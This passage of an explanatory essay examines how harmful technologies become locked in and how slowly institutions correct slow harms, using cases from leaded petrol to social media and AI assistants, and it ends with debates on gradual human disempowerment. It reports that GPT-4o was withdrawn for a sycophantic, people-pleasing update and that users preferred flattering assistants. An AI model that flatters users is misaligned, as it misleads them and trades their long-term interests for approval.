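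Each new company moves the lead up or down by one, like a running count of heads minus tails. A wins if it gets three ahead, and B wins if it gets five ahead. B therefore wins three times in eight, although it is the worse product, and the contest lasts 15 companies on average. In ordinary coin tossing, early luck matters less as the tosses add up. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a forerunner of the 1989 article, Arthur used the term non-ergodicity for the opposite case, in which small early events can decide the final outcome.

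Correcting the result becomes more expensive with each company that chooses B. A subsidy of just over 1 would have persuaded the eighth company to choose A. After 100 companies, 99 of which chose B, the next company suited to A would get 105 from B and 11 from A, so the subsidy would have to exceed 94. Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily move an economy off such a path. He also found that expectations can make lock-in worse, because buyers who foresee that B will win have a reason to choose it earlier.

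Now suppose that, after 100 companies have chosen, researchers find that B causes each of its customers a delayed harm worth 5. The next company suited to A still gets 100 from B and only 11 from A. Leaving aside the cost of moving, if all of B's customers moved to A together, those suited to A would gain 10 each and those suited to B would gain 4 each, but no company will move first.

Chance matters less when a firm sets out to win the early lead. Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said, "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas," according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. A company with enough money can attract early customers with low prices, and the product that wins this way may not be the best one for its users.

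### Platforms that many users would pay to abolish

Researchers have measured this problem for two AI systems, TikTok and Instagram. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. The usual way to value a free app is to ask people how much money they would need to give it up, and by that measure both platforms do their users a lot of good. But the measure assumes that a platform doesn't affect people who stay off it. If non-users feel left out, the amount people ask for partly reflects their fear of being the only one to leave.

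The researchers first asked each student how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They told students that they would later draw an offer at random and make it only to those who had asked for that amount or less. This gave students a reason to be truthful, because someone who would accept $50 but claimed to need $80 would miss an offer of $60.

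They then asked the same question on the assumption that all the other participants at the university would be offered money to deactivate too. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have everyone who took part on their campus deactivate, including themselves. The policy brief by Bursztyn and colleagues gives these averages for four weeks:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
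| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs if others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

The average TikTok user would demand $55 to leave the platform on their own but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on their platform's existence. When asked why they stayed, 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason. The researchers found no such trap for maps apps, which have no social side.

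The students had to believe that a campus-wide deactivation might happen. The researchers promised to carry one out if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. According to the 2023 version of the paper, students put the chance of an Instagram deactivation at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely put a lower value on the platform's existence, so the averages may understate how much people would pay for a deactivation.

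The results for TikTok depend on how the researchers asked. About 60% of its users would pay for everyone to leave, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. The gap was smaller for Instagram, where 46% would pay and 57% would prefer a world without it. The study covered four weeks and a single age group, and students' friends at other universities would still have been on the platforms. It is strong evidence that the usual measure overstates the value of these platforms, but weaker evidence about how much the typical adult would pay to be rid of them.

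Even a coordinated exit might not end the harm. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, a study of a possible TikTok ban, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that the value people put on other social apps rose more when everybody lost TikTok than when one person gave it up. People who left TikTok together would probably gather on another platform, and they would face the same value error there if it also ranked posts by engagement.

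Network effects are probably weaker for AI assistants, because a chatbot's answers don't depend on whether the user's friends have accounts. But other people's use of assistants can put pressure on those who don't use them. A student may worry that an essay written unaided will be graded against essays written with help. That student might want the whole class to stop using assistants but be unwilling to stop alone. An experiment like the one on TikTok could test this.

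### The removal and return of GPT-4o

People can also defend a system because they like it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. In August, it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but strong protests from paying customers led it to reverse the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some customers had grown attached to the model, whose style The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as complacent and people-pleasing.

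OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after its first attempt. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. By the time it was retired, only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day, partly because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. But 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would still be half a million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions a few days before the retirement. The model remained available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

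OpenAI corrected the April update to GPT-4o within days but took six months to retire the model, although it could have done either at once. The change in behaviour in April was sudden and the fault was obvious, so few people had a reason to defend the update. By August many people had used GPT-4o for months and had come to rely on what they liked about it.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August as part of a product launch and did not present the removal as a fix for flattery. The version it restored was also not the April update. Some users wanted the model back for ordinary reasons, such as unfinished creative projects. The episode shows that users' attachment can delay a model's removal, but it doesn't show that keeping GPT-4o for six more months did harm.

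OpenAI retired GPT-4o only after building some of the qualities people liked into its successors. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style and adjust the model's warmth. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, user feedback on tone also shaped the later GPT-5.3 Instant. A model can be warm without flattering users, but a developer that copies an old model's manner to win over its defenders may also copy a fault. The value error would then remain after the old model is retired.

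### Firms and voters who gain

A system that harms the public overall can still have determined defenders. Suppose that each year a system costs 100 million people $5 each and earns its owner $300 million. Removing it would save the public $500 million a year, more than the owner would lose. But the owner has reason to spend up to $300 million a year on lawyers, advertising and lobbying to keep it, while no member of the public has reason to spend more than $5 a year to remove it. The victims of such a widely spread harm therefore stay poorly organised even after everyone knows about it.

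Voters who depend on a system, such as people who sell their work through a platform or users who enjoy it, can defend it too. In the college experiment, about 40% of TikTok users did not put a negative value on its existence, so a ban would leave many of them worse off. The protests over GPT-4o show a similar imbalance, since people who missed the model had a reason to complain, while people who were better off without it may not have known it.

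A supplier can also fight removal in court. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's order, arguing that the government was punishing it for protected speech. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a California court ruled for the company on 27 August in a case about wider federal restrictions, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Business Today reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The right to sue protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it also gives the maker of a harmful system a way to delay a justified order. Anthropic's lawsuits did not stop the removal.

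### Doubts about harmful lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued since 1990 that harmful lock-in is much rarer than Arthur's model suggests. In *The Fable of the Keys* they re-examined the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived although the rival Dvorak layout was faster. They found the evidence for Dvorak's superiority poor. A wartime US Navy study that favoured the layout was badly designed and had links to its inventor, August Dvorak, and a more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists.

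They argue that someone can usually profit by ending a bad lock-in. If A is better than B, A's owner can offer early customers a discount, rent out the product or promise refunds if too few others adopt it. In the example above, a discount of just over 1 point would have won the eighth company. A large buyer can also move all its staff at once, as the Pentagon did. These remedies are most attractive when the better product is much better. The loss in the example is small, because after 100 companies the average company would have been only 1 point better off if A had won, out of a total of more than 100.

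Liebowitz and Margolis also set a strict test for calling an outcome inefficient. People must have failed to switch to a better alternative that they could have recognised and reached at a cost below the gain. A choice that was sensible at the time but turned out badly does not qualify. By that test, the decision in the earlier example to leave a harmful system running in year 8 was not inefficient.

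The college experiment is more likely to pass the test, since the average TikTok user would pay to have everyone leave, yet people stay. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that organising a joint exit has a cost, which the experiment doesn't measure.

Some organisations seem able to give up an AI model with little trouble. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that several defence technology firms were already replacing Claude within about a week of Hegseth's order. Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono* ("The Pentagon no longer uses Anthropic's Claude"), citing the news site The Information, reports that managers at Meta and Microsoft have asked staff to use less Claude and more of their own companies' tools, which would cut costs that run to billions of dollars a year. Neither report gives the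 cost of switching or shows that the switch is complete, but both suggest that a company can change models fairly easily if it has a substitute ready and hasn't built much around the old one.

The argument that someone will profit from ending a bad lock-in is weakest for slow harms. A rival can win customers with a lower price or a faster model, because buyers notice those at once. An assistant marketed as preserving its users' skills is much harder to sell, because nobody can check that claim for years. In Cheng's experiments, people also preferred the assistant that flattered them.

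## How long institutions have taken to correct slow harms in the past

Courts, regulators or legislatures may remove a harmful product even if buyers don't abandon it. Many other products have done slow harm, and the dates in those cases give a rough idea of how long each step of the correction loop can take.

### How each institution corrects a harm

A market corrects a harm when buyers notice it and choose something else, but leaded petrol escaped this check for decades. In the 1920s, General Motors (GM) found that tetraethyl lead stopped its engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. According to Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, GM and two partners set up a company to make the additive, called it Ethyl, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature. Drivers got a better engine at once, while the exhaust slowly harmed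 children who breathed it. Blends of petrol and alcohol also prevented knocking. But in 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission declared Ethyl petrol entirely safe and ordered competitors to stop criticising it, so the firms with the most to gain from warning buyers could not do so.

A court corrects a harm by making whoever caused it pay. Claimants usually have to show that the product more likely than not caused their own injury. If a product multiplies the risk of an injury by R, the chance that it caused a particular user's injury is roughly

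(R − 1) / R

This exceeds 50% only when R is greater than 2. In the earlier example of a system that slightly raises distress among a billion users, R is only about 1.05. A court applying the standard correctly would reject the claims of all 23.85 million people who needed treatment, including the 1.1 million valid ones. The formula applies when the court knows nothing else about the claimant, but a heavy user may have faced a much higher risk than average.

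Delay makes harm harder to prove because witnesses forget and companies discard records, and many legal systems bar claims after a set number of years. Small individual losses are also not worth suing over. Class actions address this by combining many claims, but they work best when a product harmed everyone in much the same way.

A regulator can restrict a product without proving who was hurt, but someone must still decide whether its makers have to show it is safe or its critics have to show it is harmful. At a conference called by the US Surgeon General in May 1925, several public health experts argued that industry should have to show that leaded petrol was safe. Frank Howard of the Ethyl company called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up over inconclusive animal experiments. A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying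 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but urged long-term research, which the Public Health Service never did. For the next 40 years, Ethyl and GM ran and paid for all the studies of the additive.

British ministers set a similarly high standard of proof in the 1980s, when they asked a panel whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children obvious harm. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* also blames some scientists for waiting for very strong evidence before accepting that one thing causes another.

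Legislatures can ban almost anything, but they respond to organised pressure. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with large stakes organise better than large groups with small ones. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a system costs 100 million people $5 a year each, and that a $10 million campaign would raise the chance of a ban by 5 percentage points. The public would gain $25 million a year on average, so the campaign is well worth its cost. But a person who gives $5 raises the chance of a ban by only one in 40 million, and on average gets back far less than a cent a year. They would also benefit from everyone else's donations even if they gave nothing. The system's owner doesn't face this problem, because it keeps the full benefit of its own lobbying.

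Olson allowed that a large group may still organise if its members get something extra for joining, or if one of them cares enough to pay for everybody. Britain's campaign against leaded petrol, CLEAR, had the support of a millionaire. The government ruled out lead-free petrol in 1981, but when a royal commission recommended it in 1983, with an election approaching, ministers agreed within half an hour.

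### Four cases by date

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* uses 14 case studies of ignored hazards to examine when the first credible warning came and what regulators then did. The table also gives the dates when each harm was well measured and when its cause was accepted.

| Case | First credible warning | Good measurement | Accepted attribution | First binding limit | Removal |
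|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol in the US | 1922 | 1965 | 1977 | 1973 | 1995 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1985 | 1988 | 1978 | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Social media and minors | 2011 | Disputed | Disputed | 2025 (Australia) | None |

These dates are judgment calls, and another historian might move some of them by several years. But in all four cases, the first binding limit came before people in authority agreed on the cause. Governments sometimes decide to act before attribution, although the correction loop puts attribution first.

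*Science for precautionary decision‑making* quotes the preface to the agency's first volume of cases as saying that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. That fits leaded petrol in 1925, when experts stated the danger plainly. It may fit less well for harms that are spread very thinly, because nobody has reliable information about them for a long time.

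### Leaded petrol

Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, gave the first warning about leaded petrol in 1922, when he told the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably stay near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General asked whether the industry had considered this. Thomas Midgley, GM's chief chemist, replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". At the 1925 conference, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

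Ethyl had suspended sales while the committee worked, so a ban in 1925 would have meant keeping the product off the market. By the mid-1930s, at least 70% of American petrol contained the additive.

The industry's researcher, Robert Kehoe, measured lead in workers who handled the additive and in colleagues at the same plant who did not. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that lead was natural and could not be very harmful. When critics objected that the second group was also exposed, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead there too. But lead had already spread too widely for the villagers to be a clean comparison group. Studies of social media now face a similar problem, because it reaches almost everyone who might serve as a control.

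The geochemist Clair Patterson solved the problem in 1965 by looking for comparison groups in the past. He and his colleagues examined mummies and Greenland ice cores, and showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Patterson then lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute.

The removal of lead from petrol began for a different reason. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters to meet new limits on air pollution. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so one of the largest companies in the country now needed unleaded petrol. In Olson's terms, the public gained an ally with a large stake of its own. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973. The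 industry claimed in a newspaper advertisement that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. Ethyl and others sued and won at first, but an appeals court upheld the rule in 1976, reasoning that under a precautionary law the regulator should act before the harm occurs.

Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the history with David Gee, did not publish his study linking lead in children's milk teeth to lower intelligence until 1979. The average loss was about 5 IQ points, which the industry dismissed as small. On a bell curve, a 5-point drop in the average doubles the number of people below 70 and more than halves the number above 130.

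The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. But the lead already in soil and dust stayed there, and poorer countries kept burning leaded petrol. The UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, after the programme and its partners had campaigned for 19 years.

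### Why ozone was the fast case

Midgley also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The harm would appear decades later as a small rise in everybody's risk of skin cancer.

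The US banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had agreed on what had caused the loss. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, while the US took 51 years to limit lead in petrol after the first warning there.

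Four things seem to have helped:

- Some uses were easy to give up. Spray cans could use other propellants or a pump, so the US could start there and leave refrigerators for later.
- Few companies made CFCs. DuPont, the largest, could expect to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would bind its competitors too. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had wanted such a level playing field for lead in his trade in the 19th century, according to Needleman and Gee, but other pottery manufacturers resisted and controls took some 30 years.
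- The first commitment was modest and open to revision. Rich countries agreed to halve their use by the end of the 1990s, and after scientists confirmed the cause in 1988, they tightened this to a full phase-out by 1996.
- The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a later fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

The ozone hole may have influenced the Montreal Protocol negotiations less than people remember. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that it had little influence on the talks because nobody could yet explain it. It did make the danger vivid to the public, because a harm that was small across most of the world had become large in one place.

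The ozone layer has still not fully recovered, because CFCs last for decades in the air. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone over Antarctica would not recover until around 2066. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed to cut those too.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

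The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked claims afterwards. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and staff examined the ones with high scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and staff had no information about why it had flagged a family. If staff found even a small mistake, the authority could demand back the whole year's benefit. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

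In 2017 one of the authority's lawyers advised that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, and the national ombudsman publicly criticised its conduct. Managers did not act on the lawyer's memo, which became public only in 2020. Until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule that a family could lose its entire childcare benefit over a small error. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. That December a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

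This was faster than the ozone case, but the harm was much easier to correct. Each family's loss was large and on record, and the single authority causing it could stop. Correction still took about three years from the lawyer's warning, and longer from the first complaints. Officials regarded the parents as possible fraudsters, which probably made their complaints easy to dismiss.

Switching off the model would not have ended the harm, because the law and the people applying it set the penalty, while the model selected whom to check. The authority stopped using the model and the courts dropped the harsh rule, but the practice of paying in advance and reclaiming later remained. Compensation has taken far longer than these changes because officials had to assess tens of thousands of families.

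### Social media and minors

In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned in a clinical report that some teenagers might develop "Facebook depression". Researchers still dispute how much social media harms young people's mental health, so there is no agreed date when the harm was measured or attributed to social media.

Social media companies had data that outsiders lacked. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, including a 2019 slide on which researchers had written that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems. It paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13, but kept the ranked feed that its researchers had studied. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court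 filings alleging that Meta had stopped a 2020 study after people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

The social media addiction lawsuit brought by Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian, was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to reach a jury, according to Duffy (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*. Kaley began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and later developed depression and body dysmorphia, an obsessive worry about one's appearance. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents, including one that said winning with teenagers meant bringing them in "as tweens". Mark Zuckerberg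 acknowledged that the company knew under-13s were using its app and said he wished it had identified them faster, according to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their platforms and caused Kaley substantial harm. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded $6 million in damages, half of them punitive. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found Meta liable for $375 million in damages for failing to protect children from sexual predators.

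Meta argued that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app. Causation was somewhat easier to prove than usual in Kaley's case, because her use was unusually heavy and her injuries had been diagnosed. A teenager whom an app made slightly unhappier would have little chance of winning in court.

The verdict required the companies to pay damages but not to redesign their products. Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026) reports that Meta's 2025 revenue was $200.97 billion. Meta's $4.2 million share of Kaley's award equals about 11 minutes of that revenue, and the New Mexico award equals about 16 hours. If all 1,500 similar cases ended with the same award and split, Meta would owe $6.3 billion, or roughly 11 days of revenue. Owing that much would give Meta a strong reason to settle or change the product, but only if the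 verdicts survive. A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn Kaley's, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Before the trial the companies had added parental controls and restrictions on teenagers' accounts. Infinite scrolling, autoplay and ranking by engagement remained.

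Australia instead chose to remove young users, and since 10 December 2025 large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance law prompts removal of 4.7M underage accounts*, although the country has only 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15. After three months, a survey by eSafety, the country's internet regulator, suggested a different result.

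| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used it at least daily | about 60% | about 58% |

The first two rows come from Anadolu's *Australia sees small drop in youth social media account ownership* (2026) and the third from the Greek news site enikos.gr's *Αυστραλία* ("Australia"). If Australia's children are spread evenly across ages, a fall of 10.3 points means about 190,000 fewer account holders. Many of the 4.7 million deleted accounts must have been duplicates or unused, or their owners must have opened new ones, so the number of deletions was a poor measure of how many children had left.

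About half of the children who kept their accounts said that no platform had ever checked their age. More than 65% reported that the law had made no difference to their lives, and use of messaging and gaming apps rose. Their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*). Fewer children reported a fear of missing out, which should happen when children leave together if that fear had kept them on the platforms. But most of them had not left, so the effects of leaving together remain untested.

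Reuters' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* (2026) reports that Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, which people also break. The government plans to double the maximum penalty for platforms, and eSafety's evaluation will run for two years. The law does not change how feeds are designed for adults or for children who get past the age checks.

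The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating design. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, in France and Spain. The European Commission opened a case within weeks, and in August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU.

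The Commission opened a broader case against TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding that the app's infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. TikTok rejected the finding, which does not itself oblige the company to change anything. Under the same law, the Commission got TikTok to remove a new feature in under four months, but after two years it had not changed the established feed. A separate case, opened in May 2024, covers Facebook and Instagram.

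### The cases nobody remembers

These four cases are a biased sample, because people write histories of disasters and rarely of problems that somebody fixed early. Suppose that institutions correct 80 out of 100 slow harms within 5 years and take 40 years over the other 20. The average delay is at most 12 years, but a historian who studies only the famous 20 will report 40 years.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes a quiet correction. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and prevent botulism, can form cancer-causing substances in the body. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add an ingredient that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of those substances. The harm was delayed and spread across many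 people, but producers could keep selling bacon and the department could test it in a laboratory.

Known cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because they leave out slow harms that nobody has noticed. To estimate a typical delay, researchers would need to collect all the warnings made in, say, 1980, and follow each one to its outcome.

### False alarms

Institutions that act early will also sometimes act against a harm that doesn't exist. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) covers such false alarms because the first volume, in 2001, had not. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency had looked for false alarms for the first volume but found none strong enough to include.

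For the 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four really were. Those four were a mass vaccination against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, delays in allowing food irradiation, and extra planting of maize against a crop disease that did not return. The risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases, and the evidence was still uncertain in another third. In most of the rest, no government had regulated the supposed risk, or critics had looked at only part of the danger or mistaken a difficult trade-off for a false alarm.

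Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but the count gives weaker support for this than it seems to. A case counted as a false alarm only if the government had acted and there was at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. About 12% of the settled cases (4 in 33) were false alarms. If all the uncertain cases also turned out to be harmless and regulated, the share would be just over half. More importantly, the sample consists of accusations by critics, so it can't show how often precautionary rules are mistaken. That would require a random sample of the rules.

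The definition also leaves out harmful alarms that no government acted on. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, vaccination rates in Britain fell, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner exclude the case because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

Critics call the precautionary principle a blunt instrument that kills new technologies, as a Cambridge Network commentary on the agency's report puts it. How much harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond. When a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier in 1976, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The government set aside $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, but the epidemic never came. In *The precautionary principle and emerging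 biological risks*, Stoto (2002) compares this with the slow response to HIV in donated blood in the early 1980s and argues that health officials tend either to respond in full or to do nothing. A member of the vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until an epidemic looked more likely. The minutes record no real discussion of the idea, and some officials thought it would take too long to distribute the vaccine later.

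## Whether institutions can correct slow harms from AI in time

In the four cases above, governments set their first binding limit between 2 and 51 years after the first credible warning. Researchers disagree about whether slow harms from AI will follow the same pattern. Some think AI is spreading slowly enough for institutions to adapt as they did before. Others think institutions correct harms to people largely because they depend on people, and that AI will reduce this dependence.

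### The argument that institutions will adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put the first view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI affects society when people use it, not when developers invent it.
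2. Use spreads slowly, because people, organisations and laws have to change first.
3. Slow spread gives institutions time to notice harms, and many places to intervene.
4. Institutions have used such time well enough in the past, so ordinary policymaking can work again.

For the second step they point to electric power, which barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. They note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. For the last step they cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers that halt the market.

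The Flash Crash is a poor guide to slow harms, because it was visible as it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved closer to this view. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that the harmful effects of sycophancy and the popularity of AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners) had surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted had not happened. They concluded that policymakers should rely less on prediction and more on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They added that they should have said more clearly that this applies to diffuse risks too.

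The argument that slow adoption gives institutions time to respond is weaker for slow harms than for effects on jobs or productivity. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing damage. It also offers little protection against a flattering assistant or an engagement-ranked feed, which can affect people from the day they start using it. Slow adoption by organisations gives more protection against loss of skill at work, because staff lose practice only once their employer has handed the task to AI.

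That essay responds to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) by the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees that AI's effect on the economy has looked normal so far, with unemployment below 5%. But he thinks that risks that even developers don't foresee justify extraordinary regulation, including stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an intervention is harder to justify if it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They point to the US government's attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

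These tests support different conclusions about a value error. A developer whose own model flatters users is directly responsible, so a rule against it would burden the right party. But the tests also favor waiting for demonstrated harm, and when harm is delayed, a government may get that proof only after the error has become too expensive to remove.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that "we are not great at normal policymaking" in the United States, where many bodies can block a decision. By May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Their argument therefore shows that institutions could correct slow harms in time, but only if they become better at policymaking than they are now.

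### The argument that AI removes the pressure to correct

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, question whether governments and companies will still have a reason to correct harms to people. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them in line partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and cooperation.
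3. AI that replaces human work weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Each system can use its power to push the others further from what people want.
6. People could therefore lose their influence gradually and, in the end, permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate how much influence they get from being needed, because no society has ever been without that influence. They follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Their closest modern comparison is the rentier state, a country funded by income such as oil revenue. Its government relies less on taxing its citizens, so it can more easily ignore them.

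If AI reduces workers' earnings, governments could have less financial reason to ban systems that harm those workers, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a system wears down the skills of 100 million workers, costing each of them $50 a year in earnings. The total loss is $5 billion, and a government that taxes earnings at 30% loses $1.5 billion of it. If a ban would cost the government $1 billion a year in tax from the system's owner, the ban pays for itself. Now suppose AI takes over half of the work, so that earnings halve and the loss per worker falls to $25. The government then loses only $0.75 billion, so the ban no longer pays for itself, even though the system still harms the same people.

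Voters could still demand the ban, so the argument depends on how much governments respond to citizens because they vote and how much because the government needs them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments protect them well, which is evidence that votes matter. Norway is another difficult case for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that a country can keep institutions it built before its government stopped needing its citizens' taxes. Building them afterwards may be much harder.

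Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one moves the problem from one to the other. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would live on its payments instead of funding it through their taxes, so they would depend on it more and have less leverage over it. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that trade and output could grow quickly while people's share of economic influence shrank, so the usual statistics would look good.

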